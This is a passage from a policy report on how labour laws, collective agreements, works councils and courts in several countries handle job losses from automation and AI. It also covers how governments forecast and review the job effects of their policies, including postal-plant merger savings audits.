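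The third obstacle was proving that technology had caused the job loss. In 1975 an arbitration board considered the case of a Reichold Chemical employee who had lost a job after several changes at once, including a new secretarial pool, a shift in duties and a replacement computer terminal. Only the terminal counted as technology, and the board ruled that technology had to be the primary cause. Most employers reorganise and automate at the same time, so they can usually argue that technology was not the primary cause.

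Arbitrators could sometimes separate layoffs caused by new technology from those with other causes. When two newspapers in Victoria merged, the company laid off 24 people. In 1980 an arbitrator found that the merger accounted for only four of the layoffs and ordered the company to reinstate the other 20 workers, because a 1974 technology clause protected them. This is one of the few recorded cases in which a rule about new technology demonstrably saved jobs. The union had bargained for a guarantee, and the arbitrator had the power to put people back to work.

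British Columbia avoided some of these problems. Every collective agreement there had to include a way to settle disputes over technology, and employers and unions could not opt out. The province's board accepted that closing a wood-chip mill was a technological change. The employer argued that it had closed the mill for economic reasons, and the board replied that most technological changes are made for economic reasons. A single layoff sometimes counted as significant. Even so, Peirce judged that the remedies usually came too late to give workers a say in the change itself.

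### Did the law make notice clauses more common?

The laws might have worked indirectly, by encouraging unions and employers to write their own rules. Peirce tested this with government records of collective agreements covering 500 or more workers. Between 1972 and 1978, the share of these agreements that required notice or consultation on new technology rose from 27.4 to 28.5 per cent. It reached 37.7 per cent in 1985, but most of that growth came too long after the federal law to be a direct response to it.

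A comparison between jurisdictions also gives the laws little credit.

| Jurisdiction | Law on technological change | Large agreements with a notice or consultation clause |
|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | Yes | 65% |
| British Columbia | Yes | 54% |
| Newfoundland | No | 53% |
| Federal | Yes | 52% |
| Nova Scotia | No | 52% |
| All Canada | Mixed | 38% |
| Saskatchewan | Yes | 28% |

Only Manitoba stands out; Saskatchewan had a very similar law but less than half as many clauses. Union strength in each province was a better guide than the law to how common the clauses were. In the pulp and paper industry, 42 of 43 large agreements had a notice clause, and most of the industry's protections were older than the laws.

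The figures could understate what the laws achieved, because a union has less reason to bargain for a notice clause where the law already requires notice. But employers who wanted to escape the federal rules needed provisions of their own, which should have pushed the figures up. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the safest reading is that the laws made no large difference.

Workers in small workplaces had less protection. In a sample of 183 agreements covering fewer than 500 workers, 28 per cent had a notice clause. In the same sample, 11.5 per cent guaranteed jobs or earnings when technology changed, compared with 22 per cent of large agreements. Only about 40 per cent of employees outside farming had union representation.

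Blair (2025), in *(Organized) work and Industry 4.0*, an essay that won a Canadian Bar Association student prize, argues that Ontario should adopt mandatory bargaining over technological change, drawing on the federal Code. Ontario has many more workers than the federal sector, so a rule there would cover more people. But if Ontario copied the federal wording, its unions would face the same definition, the same vague threshold and the same ways for employers to avoid the duty.

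### Canada's 2026 review

In April 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) began consulting on changes to federal labour law. Its proposals on AI and automation concerned training for affected workers. Unifor, the country's largest private-sector union, called this a narrow approach to technology with such wide effects in its submission, *Employment and Social Development Canada's consultation on modernizing the federal labour relations* (2026). The union asked for continuing access to information about automation instead of a single notice, and for employers to consult again whenever they expand what an AI tool does. That would cover the software update that arbitrators once refused to count, and it would fit the sequence at Infopro, where one set of tools polished style and a later one rewrote articles.

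*Submission to Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), proposes a more direct change. It would amend section 52, which contains the notice duty, to make employers negotiate retraining wherever technology will remove or restructure jobs. Workers would no longer need the board's permission to bargain about training. Retraining helps people whose jobs are going, but an employer could meet the requirement in full without keeping any of those jobs.

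The government received written submissions from 208 organisations and individuals and held 13 virtual roundtables. It concluded that parts of the system were working well and that any changes should be narrow, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada launches second round of consultations on Canada Labour Code* (2026). Technological change was not among the main measures when the government introduced Bill C-39 in September. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa tables labour law overhaul* (2026) highlights new bargaining rules, nearly 130 more compliance officers and a crackdown on employers who misclassify workers. Much of the argument since then has been about strikes. In late November the Canadian Labour Congress complained that the government's modest amendments still failed to protect the right to strike, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Labour group says Bill C-39 changes fail to protect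 workers' right to strike* (2026).

Federal civil servants bargain under a separate law, and many are still asking for basic notice. *Artificial intelligence*, published by PIPSC, the union for the government's professional staff, calls for new contract clauses giving members advance notice of AI-driven changes and a right to be consulted about them.

### Belgium's three-month rule

Belgium's national unions and employers' federations took a different approach in collective agreement no. 39, signed in December 1983. Under the agreement, an employer with at least 50 staff that has decided to invest in a new technology that will have important collective effects on jobs or working conditions must inform worker representatives in writing and consult them at least three months before introducing it. The information must cover the technology, the reasons for it and the nature of its social consequences,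 but it doesn't have to include the number of jobs at stake.

Its threshold suits automation better than Canada's. A technology's effects count as important if it affects at least half of the workers in an occupational group, and at least ten people. A company that replaced all 19 of its copy editors would easily qualify, even if they were only 6 or 7 per cent of its staff. The same change would have fallen far short of Saskatchewan's old threshold.

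The sanction addresses the difficulty of proving that technology caused a dismissal. An employer that skips the procedure may not dismiss people because of the new technology, and if it does, it owes each of them three months' pay. Until three months after the technology goes into use, the employer has to prove that a dismissal had some other cause. In most countries the worker or the union would have to prove that the technology was responsible, usually without seeing the company's plans.

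However, an employer can avoid having to prove anything by waiting. It could introduce an AI tool one summer and dismiss people the following spring, which was the timing at Infopro. Three months' pay may also be little compared with the savings from closing a department. Because the duty begins only after the employer has decided to invest, consultation is mostly about the consequences of that decision. There is little evidence on how often employers follow the procedure, so its strengths are mainly in how it is written.

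### Norway and Britain

Norwegian unions believed that workers couldn't negotiate over computers they didn't understand. In the early 1970s, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Local union members studied the systems their employers were planning and worked out what they wanted from them. Their work led to local data agreements from 1974 and a national one between the main union and employer federations in 1975.

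The national agreement required management to inform union representatives about computer systems in language that non-specialists could follow, and early enough for them to comment before management carried out its decisions. Many workplaces also elected data stewards, representatives with special responsibility for new systems. This gave unions their own expertise, which the Canadian notice did not. But the agreement mainly concerned control over how systems worked, and it did not require an estimate of job losses that anyone could later check.

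British unions wanted firmer promises, and in 1979 the Trades Union Congress advised its members to insist that employers introduce no new technology without agreement and make nobody redundant because of it. Unions representing office staff, who were facing the first word processors, signed many of the resulting technology agreements. In a survey covering 1977 to 1983, Robin Williams and Fred Steward found about 240 technology agreements, a small number for a country with tens of thousands of unionised workplaces.

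Few employers accepted the full demand. Agreements that protected jobs usually did so by ruling out compulsory redundancies for existing staff. An employer could keep that promise and still shrink its typing pool by not replacing people who left. British collective agreements are not normally enforceable in court, so a union's main sanction was industrial action. As unemployment rose in the early 1980s and unions lost more than two million members, that threat became much less credible, and fewer employers signed new agreements.

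### Contracts that guarantee jobs

Some Canadian unions obtained stronger guarantees than the British ones. In 1972 the public broadcaster CBC promised that, while the agreement lasted, it would not lay off any worker past probation because of technological change. Job guarantees usually protect only the people already employed, but in 1978 B.C. Telephone extended its protection to people it hired later, once they had two years' seniority. It also set up a joint committee whose neutral chair could decide disputes.

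Recent American contracts combine notice with a similar range of promises:

- **Hotels.** The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with the big Las Vegas casino companies require advance notice of new technology and training for the workers affected. Anyone who loses a job to it receives $2,000 for each year of service, so a housekeeper with 15 years would get $30,000.
- **Ports.** The dockworkers' contract for the East and Gulf coasts, which members ratified in February 2025, bars fully automated terminals and ties new semi-automated equipment to staffing levels. It runs until 2030.
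- **Film and television.** Under the 2023 writers' contract, studios had to tell writers when material they handed over came from AI, and could not credit AI as a writer. Actors won a right to consent to digital replicas of themselves.
- **Video games.** A 2023 agreement between the Communications Workers of America and ZeniMax, a studio group owned by Microsoft, requires the company to tell the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and to bargain over it on request.

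Only the ports contract limits the technology itself and ties the technology it still allows to a number of jobs. The casino clause makes each displacement more expensive, which might save some jobs, but it mainly softens the loss for displaced workers. The writers' AI clauses protect credit and pay. The same contract's minimum staffing rule for television writing rooms doesn't mention AI, but it probably does more to keep writers employed.

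There is little evidence so far that any of these clauses has saved jobs. Film and television production fell sharply after 2022, largely because studios cut their spending on streaming, so a count of writers' jobs before and after the contract would mostly reflect that decline. The port clause will be easier to check, because anyone with access to a terminal can compare the crew with the one the contract requires.

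French law also produces agreements, by requiring companies with at least 300 employees to negotiate regularly over how they expect jobs and skills to change, whether or not they plan to introduce a particular technology. This avoids disputes about what counts as new technology, but a company can discuss its general outlook for years without saying how a given system will affect a given department.

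### Why unions seldom used these rules

The definitions and thresholds are the best-supported explanation for low use. Unions won four of nine cases at the board in British Columbia, which had a broader definition and no opt-outs, but one of about 42 in the federal sector and Saskatchewan. The numbers are small, and British Columbia's unions were stronger than Saskatchewan's, but the reasons boards and arbitrators gave for rejecting claims also support this explanation.

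The definitions explain unions' losses better than they explain why so few unions applied. Opt-outs probably kept some cases from being filed, as the federal board's chairman suggested. Earlier losses probably did too, since a union that had watched others lose for a decade had little reason to pay lawyers to try.

Falling union membership explains Britain's experience well, but not Canada's, where the rules were little used from the first year. Weak sanctions also help explain Britain's experience, but Canada's board could halt a project and reinstate workers. That power had little effect because the board almost never accepted that the rules applied. Quick rulings may matter more than severe sanctions. Unifor complains that the present federal board can't respond quickly when employers bargain in bad faith, and a ruling on software does little good after the employer has reorganised around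 it.

None of the four countries' rules required anyone to compare the employer's forecast with what happened. Canada's notices would be the best material for such a comparison, since each one gives a date, a number of workers and the expected effect on them. But under the Code, employers send the notices to the union and don't have to report the outcome. A researcher could still ask the unions for old notices and match them with employers' staffing records. Unifor, which has nearly 70,000 members in the federal sector, would be a sensible place to start.

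## Do stronger worker rights change what automation does to jobs?

Canadian unions could seldom bargain over automation, because they first had to prove that a technological change had occurred and that it affected enough people. Works councils in Germany and France have stronger rights. Employers must tell them about new technology, and German councils can also force an employer to compensate people harmed by the technology. The evidence suggests that German works councils help existing workers keep their jobs when employers introduce robots. It is much less clear that they increase the total number of jobs, because a company can keep all its staff and hire fewer new people.

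### What a German works council can do

Workers in Germany can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Only about 9 per cent of eligible workplaces had one in 2016, but these employed around four in ten workers. The Works Constitution Act sets out the councils' rights.

Suppose an insurer with 600 staff at one site plans to process claims with AI and expects to need 80 fewer people. Section 90 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, which names AI, requires the insurer to tell the works council early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. Section 92 requires it to share documents on its present and future staffing needs and on what it intends to do about them. This second duty is the closest German law comes to a job-impact assessment, and it applies even if the insurer plans no dismissals.

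The council may not know enough about AI to judge the plan, so section 80 lets it call in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but not when the subject is AI. The council can also propose alternatives, such as shorter hours or retraining. The insurer can reject these but must explain why, and because it has more than 100 staff, it must do so in writing.

Some disputes between an employer and a works council go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who votes only to break a tie. The employer pays for the committee, and its decisions on certain subjects bind both sides. A works council can't call a strike, so the committee is its main source of bargaining power.

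| Right | What the council can do | Effect on the insurer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information on technology and staffing (sections 90 and 92) | Comment and propose alternatives | Some delay |
| Expert on AI (section 80) | Get independent advice | Some delay and a small cost |
| Software that monitors staff (section 87) | Refuse consent | Stops the software until the two sides agree or the committee decides |
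| Retraining (section 97) | Ask the committee to impose it | Higher cost |
| Talks on a major change (sections 111 and 112) | Negotiate over whether and how it happens | Delay |
| Social plan (section 112) | Ask the committee to impose compensation | Higher cost |
| Individual dismissals (section 102) | Object, for example because retraining would allow the worker to stay | Delay, and any dismissal without consultation is void |

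The strongest of these rights covers surveillance. Most modern business software records who did what, so most AI tools need the council's consent. But the committee decides how the insurer may use the tool and its data, not whether 80 people should lose their work. A council can try to trade its consent for a promise on jobs, which the insurer might accept to avoid months of delay.

### Talks the employer must hold and compensation it must pay

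The Act requires two separate negotiations on a major change, one on whether, when and how it will happen and one on the social plan. The employer only has to try to reach the first agreement, although *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a summary by Berlin's Business Location Center, says that employers must conclude both. People dismissed without such an attempt can sue for compensation, but the committee can't impose a deal that keeps their jobs. Regional labour courts disagree about whether courts can halt dismissals while the talks continue.

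The social plan is binding even if the employer never agrees to it. The committee must consider how easily the workers could find other jobs, but it can't set payments so high that they endanger the company or the remaining jobs.

If a plan consists only of job cuts, the council can force a social plan only above certain thresholds. At a workplace with more than 500 staff, the cuts must reach 10 per cent of the workforce and at least 60 people, so the insurer's 80 cuts qualify. At a workplace with between 250 and 500 staff, cutting 15 per cent of the workforce or 60 people is enough. Infopro had just under 300 staff when it decided to replace its 19 copy editors, so the same cuts at a German publisher of that size would have been well below the threshold.

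These thresholds apply only when the change is purely a staff reduction. If the employer is also introducing "entirely new work methods" and the change could seriously harm a large part of the staff, the works council can argue that the thresholds don't apply. A German employer planning a modest cut therefore has an incentive to attribute it to falling sales, while the works council has an incentive to attribute it to new software.

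A social plan can be expensive, but automation saves wages every year. Closing its Bochum factory cost Nokia about €87,000 per worker. At that rate, the insurer would pay about €7 million for 80 people. If each job had cost €60,000 a year, the savings would cover the bill in about 17 months. A social plan might therefore stop a project with small or doubtful savings, but probably not one that clearly works.

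Employers can also avoid the council. In interviews and group discussions at German companies for *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), participants often couldn't agree on what counted as AI. Vendors sometimes advertise the AI in their personnel software to win customers and sometimes play it down so that works councils won't examine it. Some functions have moved out of the local council's jurisdiction. The definition of AI matters less for monitoring, because the council's right there covers any software that can track staff.

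### French courts can switch a tool off

French works councils have less power to bargain over technology, but they can delay it. A consultation can hold up an AI tool for one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. If the employer skips the consultation, the council can ask a judge, who can suspend use of the tool until the consultation is over.

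In February 2025, a court in Nanterre issued France's first ruling on AI at work. According to the legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the employer wanted to test several AI applications, and its works council had repeatedly asked to be consulted. Management opened a consultation only after the council sued. Mondaq reports that the court still suspended the project and fined the company.

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Ruling |
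|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications, in a pilot | Consultation required, project suspended |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Infopro's generative AI tools | Consultation required, tools suspended |
| Paris, September 2025 | A new version of a personnel chatbot | No consultation needed on the new version |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two programs for managing skills | Consultation required |
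| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed |

The Créteil ruling was the first to rest expressly on the introduction of new technology, according to CMS. The January 2026 case shows how broadly judges have interpreted "new technology". CS Group France had been using one program in two business units to record employees' skills and produce CVs. When the licence ran out, the company told its central works council that two other programs would replace it. The council asked for a consultation in September 2025 and sued in November, and the company paused both new programs until the court ruled, according to the order of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026).

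The judge found that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did little more. CS Group still had to consult, because the programs would now reach all employees and their data would feed into annual appraisals. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* calls some of the reasoning in these cases legally debatable, but adds that judges have generally sided with works councils on the need for consultation. They have been less consistent about the right to an expert. Judging a tool by its effects would have helped the Canadian unions whose claims failed because software didn't count as new equipment.

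These rulings delayed the tools, but there is no sign that they saved jobs. Infopro is the only one of these employers whose later job cuts are well documented. Its consultation ended within about five months of the Créteil ruling, and the copy-editing cuts followed in the spring. A court later suspended eight of those cuts, but in a separate case. There seems to be no public account of what the two companies in the Nanterre cases did with their tools afterwards, or whether they cut jobs. CS Group's programs kept records of skills, so they were unlikely to replace many people directly.

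The French judges had to decide whether a tool would affect working conditions, but not how many jobs it would remove. A company can therefore lose such a case and complete the consultation without ever producing a figure for job losses.

### Companies with works councils are different

Comparing companies that have works councils with companies that don't can give the wrong answer, because large companies are more likely to have a council and also buy more technology. In a 2016 survey of German workplaces, 87 per cent of those with more than 500 staff had a works council, compared with 20 per cent of those with fewer than 200.

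Genz and co-authors (2019), cited in Belloc, Burdin and Landini's *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), used the same survey, in which workplaces rated their digital equipment against that of others in their sector. In the raw answers, workplaces with works councils gave higher ratings than those without. After the researchers allowed for size, industry and type of workforce, workplaces with councils gave slightly lower ratings, about 5.8 on a ten-point scale against 6.1. The gap barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to the workplaces without councils that most resembled those with them. Where much of the work was physically hard, works councils were associated with more digital equipment, perhaps because the machines spared people heavy lifting.

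This method can correct only for differences that the survey records. Workers may set up a council because they expect restructuring, which would make councils look harmful. The bias could also run the other way. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2021) finds that companies with worker representation tend to have jobs that are harder to automate, so a study that ignored this could credit the representatives with saving jobs that were never at risk.

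In *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, Stettes reports that a 2022 survey by the employer-funded German Economic Institute found no significant difference in the number of digital technologies used by companies with and without worker representation. The two German results are similar and suggest that works councils slow the adoption of digital technology slightly or not at all. Neither measures how the technology affected jobs.

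### Robots arrived and existing workers stayed

Much of the best evidence on automation and jobs in Germany comes from studies of industrial robots. In *German Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) estimated that each robot removed two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014. They put the total at about 275,000 jobs, or 23 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment, and found that new service jobs made up for the loss.

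The researchers compared local labour markets, using each area's mix of industries to predict how many robots it would get. For example, they would predict more robots in an area with many car factories than in one with many food factories. Because the prediction doesn't depend on any one company's decisions, it reduces the risk of mistaking growth or decline that had already begun for an effect of robots.

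In Germany, almost none of the job loss from factory robots fell on existing workers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that their jobs became more stable, while young people entering the labour market bore most of the loss. An earlier presentation by Dauth and colleagues also found that the adjustment came entirely through the hiring of new workers. Companies retrained their staff for other work, partly because German law makes dismissals expensive. Productivity rose, but wages and workers' share of income fell.

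These results cover all of Germany, including factories without works councils, so they don't show what the councils contributed. Belloc and colleagues cite as one clue the 2021 study's finding that robots displaced fewer workers where unions were strong.

The most direct test is *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), which matched employment records to data on which German plants had installed robots. Existing workers were less likely to leave a plant during automation if it had a works council. The difference shrank when labour was scarce, presumably because employers then wanted to keep people anyway. Older workers, who have more trouble finding another employer, benefited most in both pay and employment. Works councils didn't reduce the use of robots, but plants with works councils bought higher-quality robots and trained more workers.

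This is good evidence that works councils protect existing staff, but plants with works councils may be more generous employers, and their generosity would also matter less when every employer was short of workers. A lower risk of leaving also doesn't mean more jobs, because a plant that needs 20 fewer people can keep everyone and leave the next 20 vacancies unfilled.

### What happens at a legal threshold

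Laws that give workers new rights above a certain company size allow a cleaner comparison, because companies can't easily choose what size they were before the law passed. A 1991 Finnish law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, before and after the law.

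In an average year, about 17 per cent of workers in the smaller companies left for unemployment or otherwise stopped working. The law reduced this by 2.2 percentage points in the companies it covered. In a company of 200 people, that is four or five fewer departures a year. Many companies crossed the threshold after 1988, and allowing for this raises the estimate to 5.7 points. The result depends on the method, however. A simpler comparison that ignored differences between industries and companies gave a reduction of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

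The Finnish representatives had little formal power. Many worked through advisory bodies, and fewer than 5 per cent of those in a 2020 survey thought they could influence decisions on production or investment. Harju and colleagues suggest that sharing information prevented some layoffs. Workers may accept temporary measures if they can see that a fall in orders is real, and they may know things that managers have missed. For example, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed AI-related job cuts in 2025 after its union challenged them.

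The main threat to Finnish jobs at the time was a deep recession, not automation. Unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent to about 16.5 per cent. A company waiting for its customers to return has a reason to keep its staff that it would not have if software had permanently taken over their work.

A second Finnish reform, in 2008, lowered the company-size threshold for shop-floor representation from 30 employees to 20. Finland did this partly to comply with the EU's Information and Consultation Directive, so the reform is a rare, partial test of the directive's effects. Harju and colleagues found no effect on layoffs and almost none on pay or productivity. But the smallest companies got a weaker set of rights, and surveys suggest that slightly more than half of them already had a representative.

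Workers in Italy can set up a representative body in companies with more than 15 employees. Belloc and colleagues compared companies just above and just below that size. Representation raised the share of companies buying advanced digital tools, such as data analysis software, by 6 percentage points, but had no clear effect on buying robots. Companies with representatives trained more workers, but they did not differ from the others in hiring, departures, total employment growth or the age of their staff.

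The result for digital tools changed with the statistical method, so it isn't very reliable. A company with 16 workers also isn't much of a guide to an insurer with 600. But the study measured both hiring and departures, and found no sign that representatives protected existing workers at the expense of new ones.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a different right, which gives German workers seats on the board that supervises a company's management. Unlike a works council, board members don't negotiate over changes at a particular workplace. A 1994 reform removed this right from certain new companies but not from older ones, so the researchers could compare the two groups. According to Belloc and colleagues, the seats had no effect on wages and increased investment in buildings and equipment. This is evidence against the fear that worker representatives discourage investment, but it is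 weak evidence about automation. Other research, cited by Harju and colleagues, suggests that board seats reduce dismissals in Germany and the Nordic countries.

### Saved jobs or fewer new ones?

The claim that representation protects existing workers has the most support. The German robot study and the main Finnish study both support it, although one covers robots in factories and the other a recession. The Italian study and the second Finnish reform found no such protection, but they covered very small companies and weak rights. A reasonable conclusion is that strong rights in larger companies reduce the number of people who lose their jobs, and that weak rights in small ones make little difference.

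Works councils may plausibly shift the loss to people not yet hired, but the evidence for this is indirect. In Germany, which has strong worker rights, the loss from robots fell on young people, but dismissal laws alone could have caused this. Companies with no worker representatives also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes early signs that generative AI is displacing mainly younger and less experienced workers, and much of that evidence comes from the United States, where works councils barely exist.

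Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) also argue that studies of local areas can't show whom an individual company hires or replaces. They expect young workers to gain from robots because young workers learn new tasks more easily. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare hiring after automation at similar plants with and without works councils. They could probably do this with the German data that Findeisen and colleagues used.

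A rule that protects existing workers could also discourage companies from growing. French companies bunch just below 50 employees, the size at which many legal duties begin and works councils gain wider powers. Harju and colleagues note that the main study of this threshold, by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), attributes the bunching mostly to dismissal rules rather than works councils. In Finland, companies didn't bunch below 150 employees after the 1991 law, which suggests that employers didn't consider the new right expensive.

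No study seems to have measured whether works councils change the number of jobs lost to generative AI. The results for robots may not apply, because German works councils have most power when an employer dismisses people, and offices can often shrink without dismissals. If a tenth of the insurer's 600 employees resign or retire each year, it could remove all 80 posts in 16 months by not replacing the people who leave. Departures that the employer arranges through termination agreements count towards the social plan thresholds, but ordinary resignations and retirements do not. The council would have a right to see the staffing plan, propose alternatives and object to certain hires, but it couldn't make the insurer hire anyone.

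## What happens when governments must forecast job effects?

Governments also forecast job effects when they propose a regulation, a policy or a change to a public service. Like employers, they often don't have to check whether the forecast was right. The US Postal Service is an exception, because its rules call for an estimate of savings before it merges two mail-sorting plants and a review afterwards. In the cases auditors have examined, actual savings ranged from 6 per cent of the forecast to almost five times the forecast. Poor forecasting explains only part of that range.

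### South Korea and China

South Korea has assessed the job effects of government policy since 2010, a duty set out in article 13 of its Framework Act on Employment Policy (Korea Legislation Research Institute translation). The Ministry of Employment and Labor chooses which policies to assess, and they can come from any ministry. A research team of at least three people spends more than six months on each one, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment "Selected 8 Tasks for Employment Impact Assessment"* (2024). The teams analyse how the policy affects the number and quality of jobs and recommend ways to make it better for employment.

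The ministry chose only eight topics in 2024, so most Korean policies must have gone without an assessment. The topics were also broad, such as support for older people in work and the divide between secure and insecure jobs. Such advice may well help ministers, but nobody can check it later unless the team also forecasts a number for a fixed date. MLex's *South Korea launches forum to assess AI, carbon-neutrality impacts on labor market* (2025) reports that the ministry set up a forum of 12 experts in November 2025 to consider how AI and carbon-neutrality policy will affect the labour market. The forum covers medium- to long-term effects, not the effect of any particular AI system.

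China's plans are broader. In September 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council told officials to assess job creation and unemployment risk whenever they draw up major policies or decide on major projects. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for stronger assessment of the employment risks of AI applications. Each document has only about a sentence on the subject and sets no method for the assessments. The documents are good evidence of what the government intends, but not of what local officials do.

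### New York's job impact statements

New York State's law is much more specific. Since 1996, the State Administrative Procedure Act has required state agencies to consider how a proposed regulation would affect jobs (New York State Senate, *Job impact*). If the rule may reduce the number of full-time jobs in the state by more than 100 in its first two years, the agency must write a job impact statement. The statement gives the types of job affected, the approximate number of each, any region that would suffer most, and what the agency has done to limit the harm.

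This forecast is well designed in some ways. It covers a fixed period, counts part-time work in full-time equivalents, and compares the number of jobs with the number there would be without the rule. But the section doesn't require anyone to check the forecast after the two years end. The threshold also applies to the whole state, so a rule that closed a small town's only mill and eliminated 90 jobs wouldn't need a statement.

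An agency that expects less harm than this only has to declare that the rule will have no substantial adverse impact on jobs, usually with a summary of how it reached that view. The New York State Department of Labor (2026) did so in June when it proposed to repeal regulations that it no longer had the power to use. That was reasonable, since repealing them can't put anyone out of work. But the law provides nearly all the wording, and an agency that has done very little analysis can make the same declaration. Agencies publish these notices in the state's official register, so a researcher could count how many contain an estimate and how many contain only the standard wording.

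Agencies that don't know how a rule will affect jobs must also ask other agencies and the public for help, but if they still can't tell, they may adopt the rule anyway. The state's commissioners of labor and economic development can jointly demand more analysis, which delays the rule by up to 90 days. After that, the agency can go ahead even if the commissioners remain dissatisfied.

Under the job impact section of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to summarise its method if it says there will be no harm to jobs, but not if it predicts harm. The State Senate bill *An Act to amend the state administrative procedure act* (2019) would have made agencies release the data and methods behind their job impact statements and count large falls in pay and hours as harm. The law still didn't include these changes at the end of 2024.

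### A duty that courts would not enforce

Since 1977, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a duty to study job losses. Congress added this duty to the Clean Air Act because the public feared that enforcing the Act would eliminate jobs, according to a summary of *Murray Energy Corporation v. Administrator of Environmental Protection Agency*. Section 321(a), quoted in full in Mondaq's *EPA Does Not Have a Non-Discretionary Duty to Assess the Impact*, directs the EPA to conduct "continuing evaluations of potential loss or shifts of employment" that may result from the Act, and to investigate threatened plant closures where appropriate.

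Murray Energy, a coal company, sued the EPA for neglecting this duty. In October 2016 a federal judge in West Virginia agreed and ordered the agency to plan how to meet it. The judge then rejected the EPA's plan and imposed another, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *4th Circuit Sides with EPA on Jobs Analysis Requirement*. In June 2017 an appeals court threw out the case because the lower court had no jurisdiction, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

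The appeal court held that the Clean Air Act lets courts order the EPA to carry out a specific duty, whereas section 321(a) is a "broad, open-ended statutory mandate", as quoted by Courthouse News. The section doesn't specify which rules the EPA must evaluate, or when. The court didn't decide that the EPA had done enough, and the duty is still law, but an employer or a union can't use this kind of lawsuit to enforce it.

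Economists have estimated the Act's effect on jobs independently of the EPA. Michael Greenstone compared counties that were under strict air-quality rules with counties that weren't. In 2002 he estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved from one group of counties to the other, so the figure isn't a national total. It also can't be used to judge the EPA's forecasts without a prediction, made before the rules, for the same places and years.

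### Forecast and result at the Postal Service

The Postal Service has had too many sorting plants for years, mainly because people send fewer letters. It cut the number from 673 in 2006 to 461 in 2011, often by moving one plant's work to another. GAO reported in 2010 that managers write a feasibility study before a merger, which must cover effects on staff as well as savings. They write a review about six months after the merger and a final one after a full year.

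The forecasts are in dollars and work hours, not jobs, but nearly all the savings come from cutting work hours. About 2,080 hours equal one full-time job for a year. Falling mail volume is the main reason for the mergers, so they aren't a pure test of automation. Still, the managers have to estimate how many hours the work will need afterwards, as a company installing new software would.

Auditors from GAO and from the Postal Service's own inspector general, who is independent of its management, have compared forecasts with results several times.

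| What the Postal Service changed | Forecast saving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mergers approved in 2005 | $28 million a year | $19 million in local managers' reviews, $28 million after headquarters revised them |
| 35 mergers, 2009–2011 | About $100 million a year | $467 million a year in managers' reviews |
| Longer sorting day, 2016–2017 | $1.61 billion over two years | $292 million claimed, $91 million confirmed by auditors |
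| All sorting plants, 2022–2024 | 28.1 million hours | 17.3 million hours |
| New regional centre in Richmond, 2024 | 239,703 hours | 252,694 hours |

All years are the Postal Service's financial years, which end in September.

### Reviews that counted too much

For 34 of the 35 mergers, the reviews showed larger savings than managers had forecast. But those figures included the effects of everything else that had changed at the plants, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Post-Implementation Review Process* (2012). During the same period, the Postal Service was offering early retirement, shortening the day shift and restructuring its staff.

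In South Florida, managers had forecast savings of $2.8 million but reported $48 million. Most of the difference came from closing an annex in Miami and opening a new logistics centre. Even without South Florida, the other 34 mergers together reported more than four times their forecast savings. Other projects could also make a merger look worse. A New Jersey merger was forecast to save $2.7 million but recorded a loss of about $760,000, because its review included the cost of installing three new sorting machines.

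Managers also counted some savings twice. Two Florida plants, Lakeland and Manasota, sent work to Tampa, and managers claimed the same reductions there in the reviews of both mergers.

Part of the surplus was probably real, since productivity at the plants that took on the extra work rose by 14 per cent, when managers had forecast 5 per cent. But the reviews had no comparison group, and mail was declining everywhere in those years, so some of the saving would probably have happened anyway.

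Managers finished 32 of the 35 final reviews late and said the rules gave them too little time. Late reviews are less useful for correcting the next forecast, and the Postal Service was already planning many more mergers.

### Who writes the review

Six months into the nine mergers approved in 2005, local managers estimated that the mergers would save $19 million a year, a third less than forecast. Headquarters then revised the total to $28 million, almost exactly the original forecast, according to GAO's 2007 report *U.S. Postal Service*. Headquarters had finished checking only three of the nine reviews by then.

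One large merger accounted for 60 per cent of the revised savings. Excluding that merger, the studies had forecast savings of $10.7 million, local managers expected $2.15 million and headquarters calculated $11.25 million. At one site, headquarters' calculations changed a loss of $2.6 million into a gain of just over $1 million.

Headquarters may have been right to correct the results. Officials told GAO that unfinished reviews sometimes missed real savings and that local managers used different methods. But the people who had approved the mergers were also deciding whether they had worked, and their corrections brought the results back in line with the forecast. The rules at the time didn't set standard data sources or formulas, so an outsider couldn't easily tell which total was better.

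The same weakness affected the forecasts. In one merger, district managers' figures suggested that a plant couldn't handle the extra mail, but the area managers above them calculated that it could. The Postal Service went ahead based on the area managers' figures, then had to suspend the merger several months later because the plant needed more equipment.

### Savings that did not arrive

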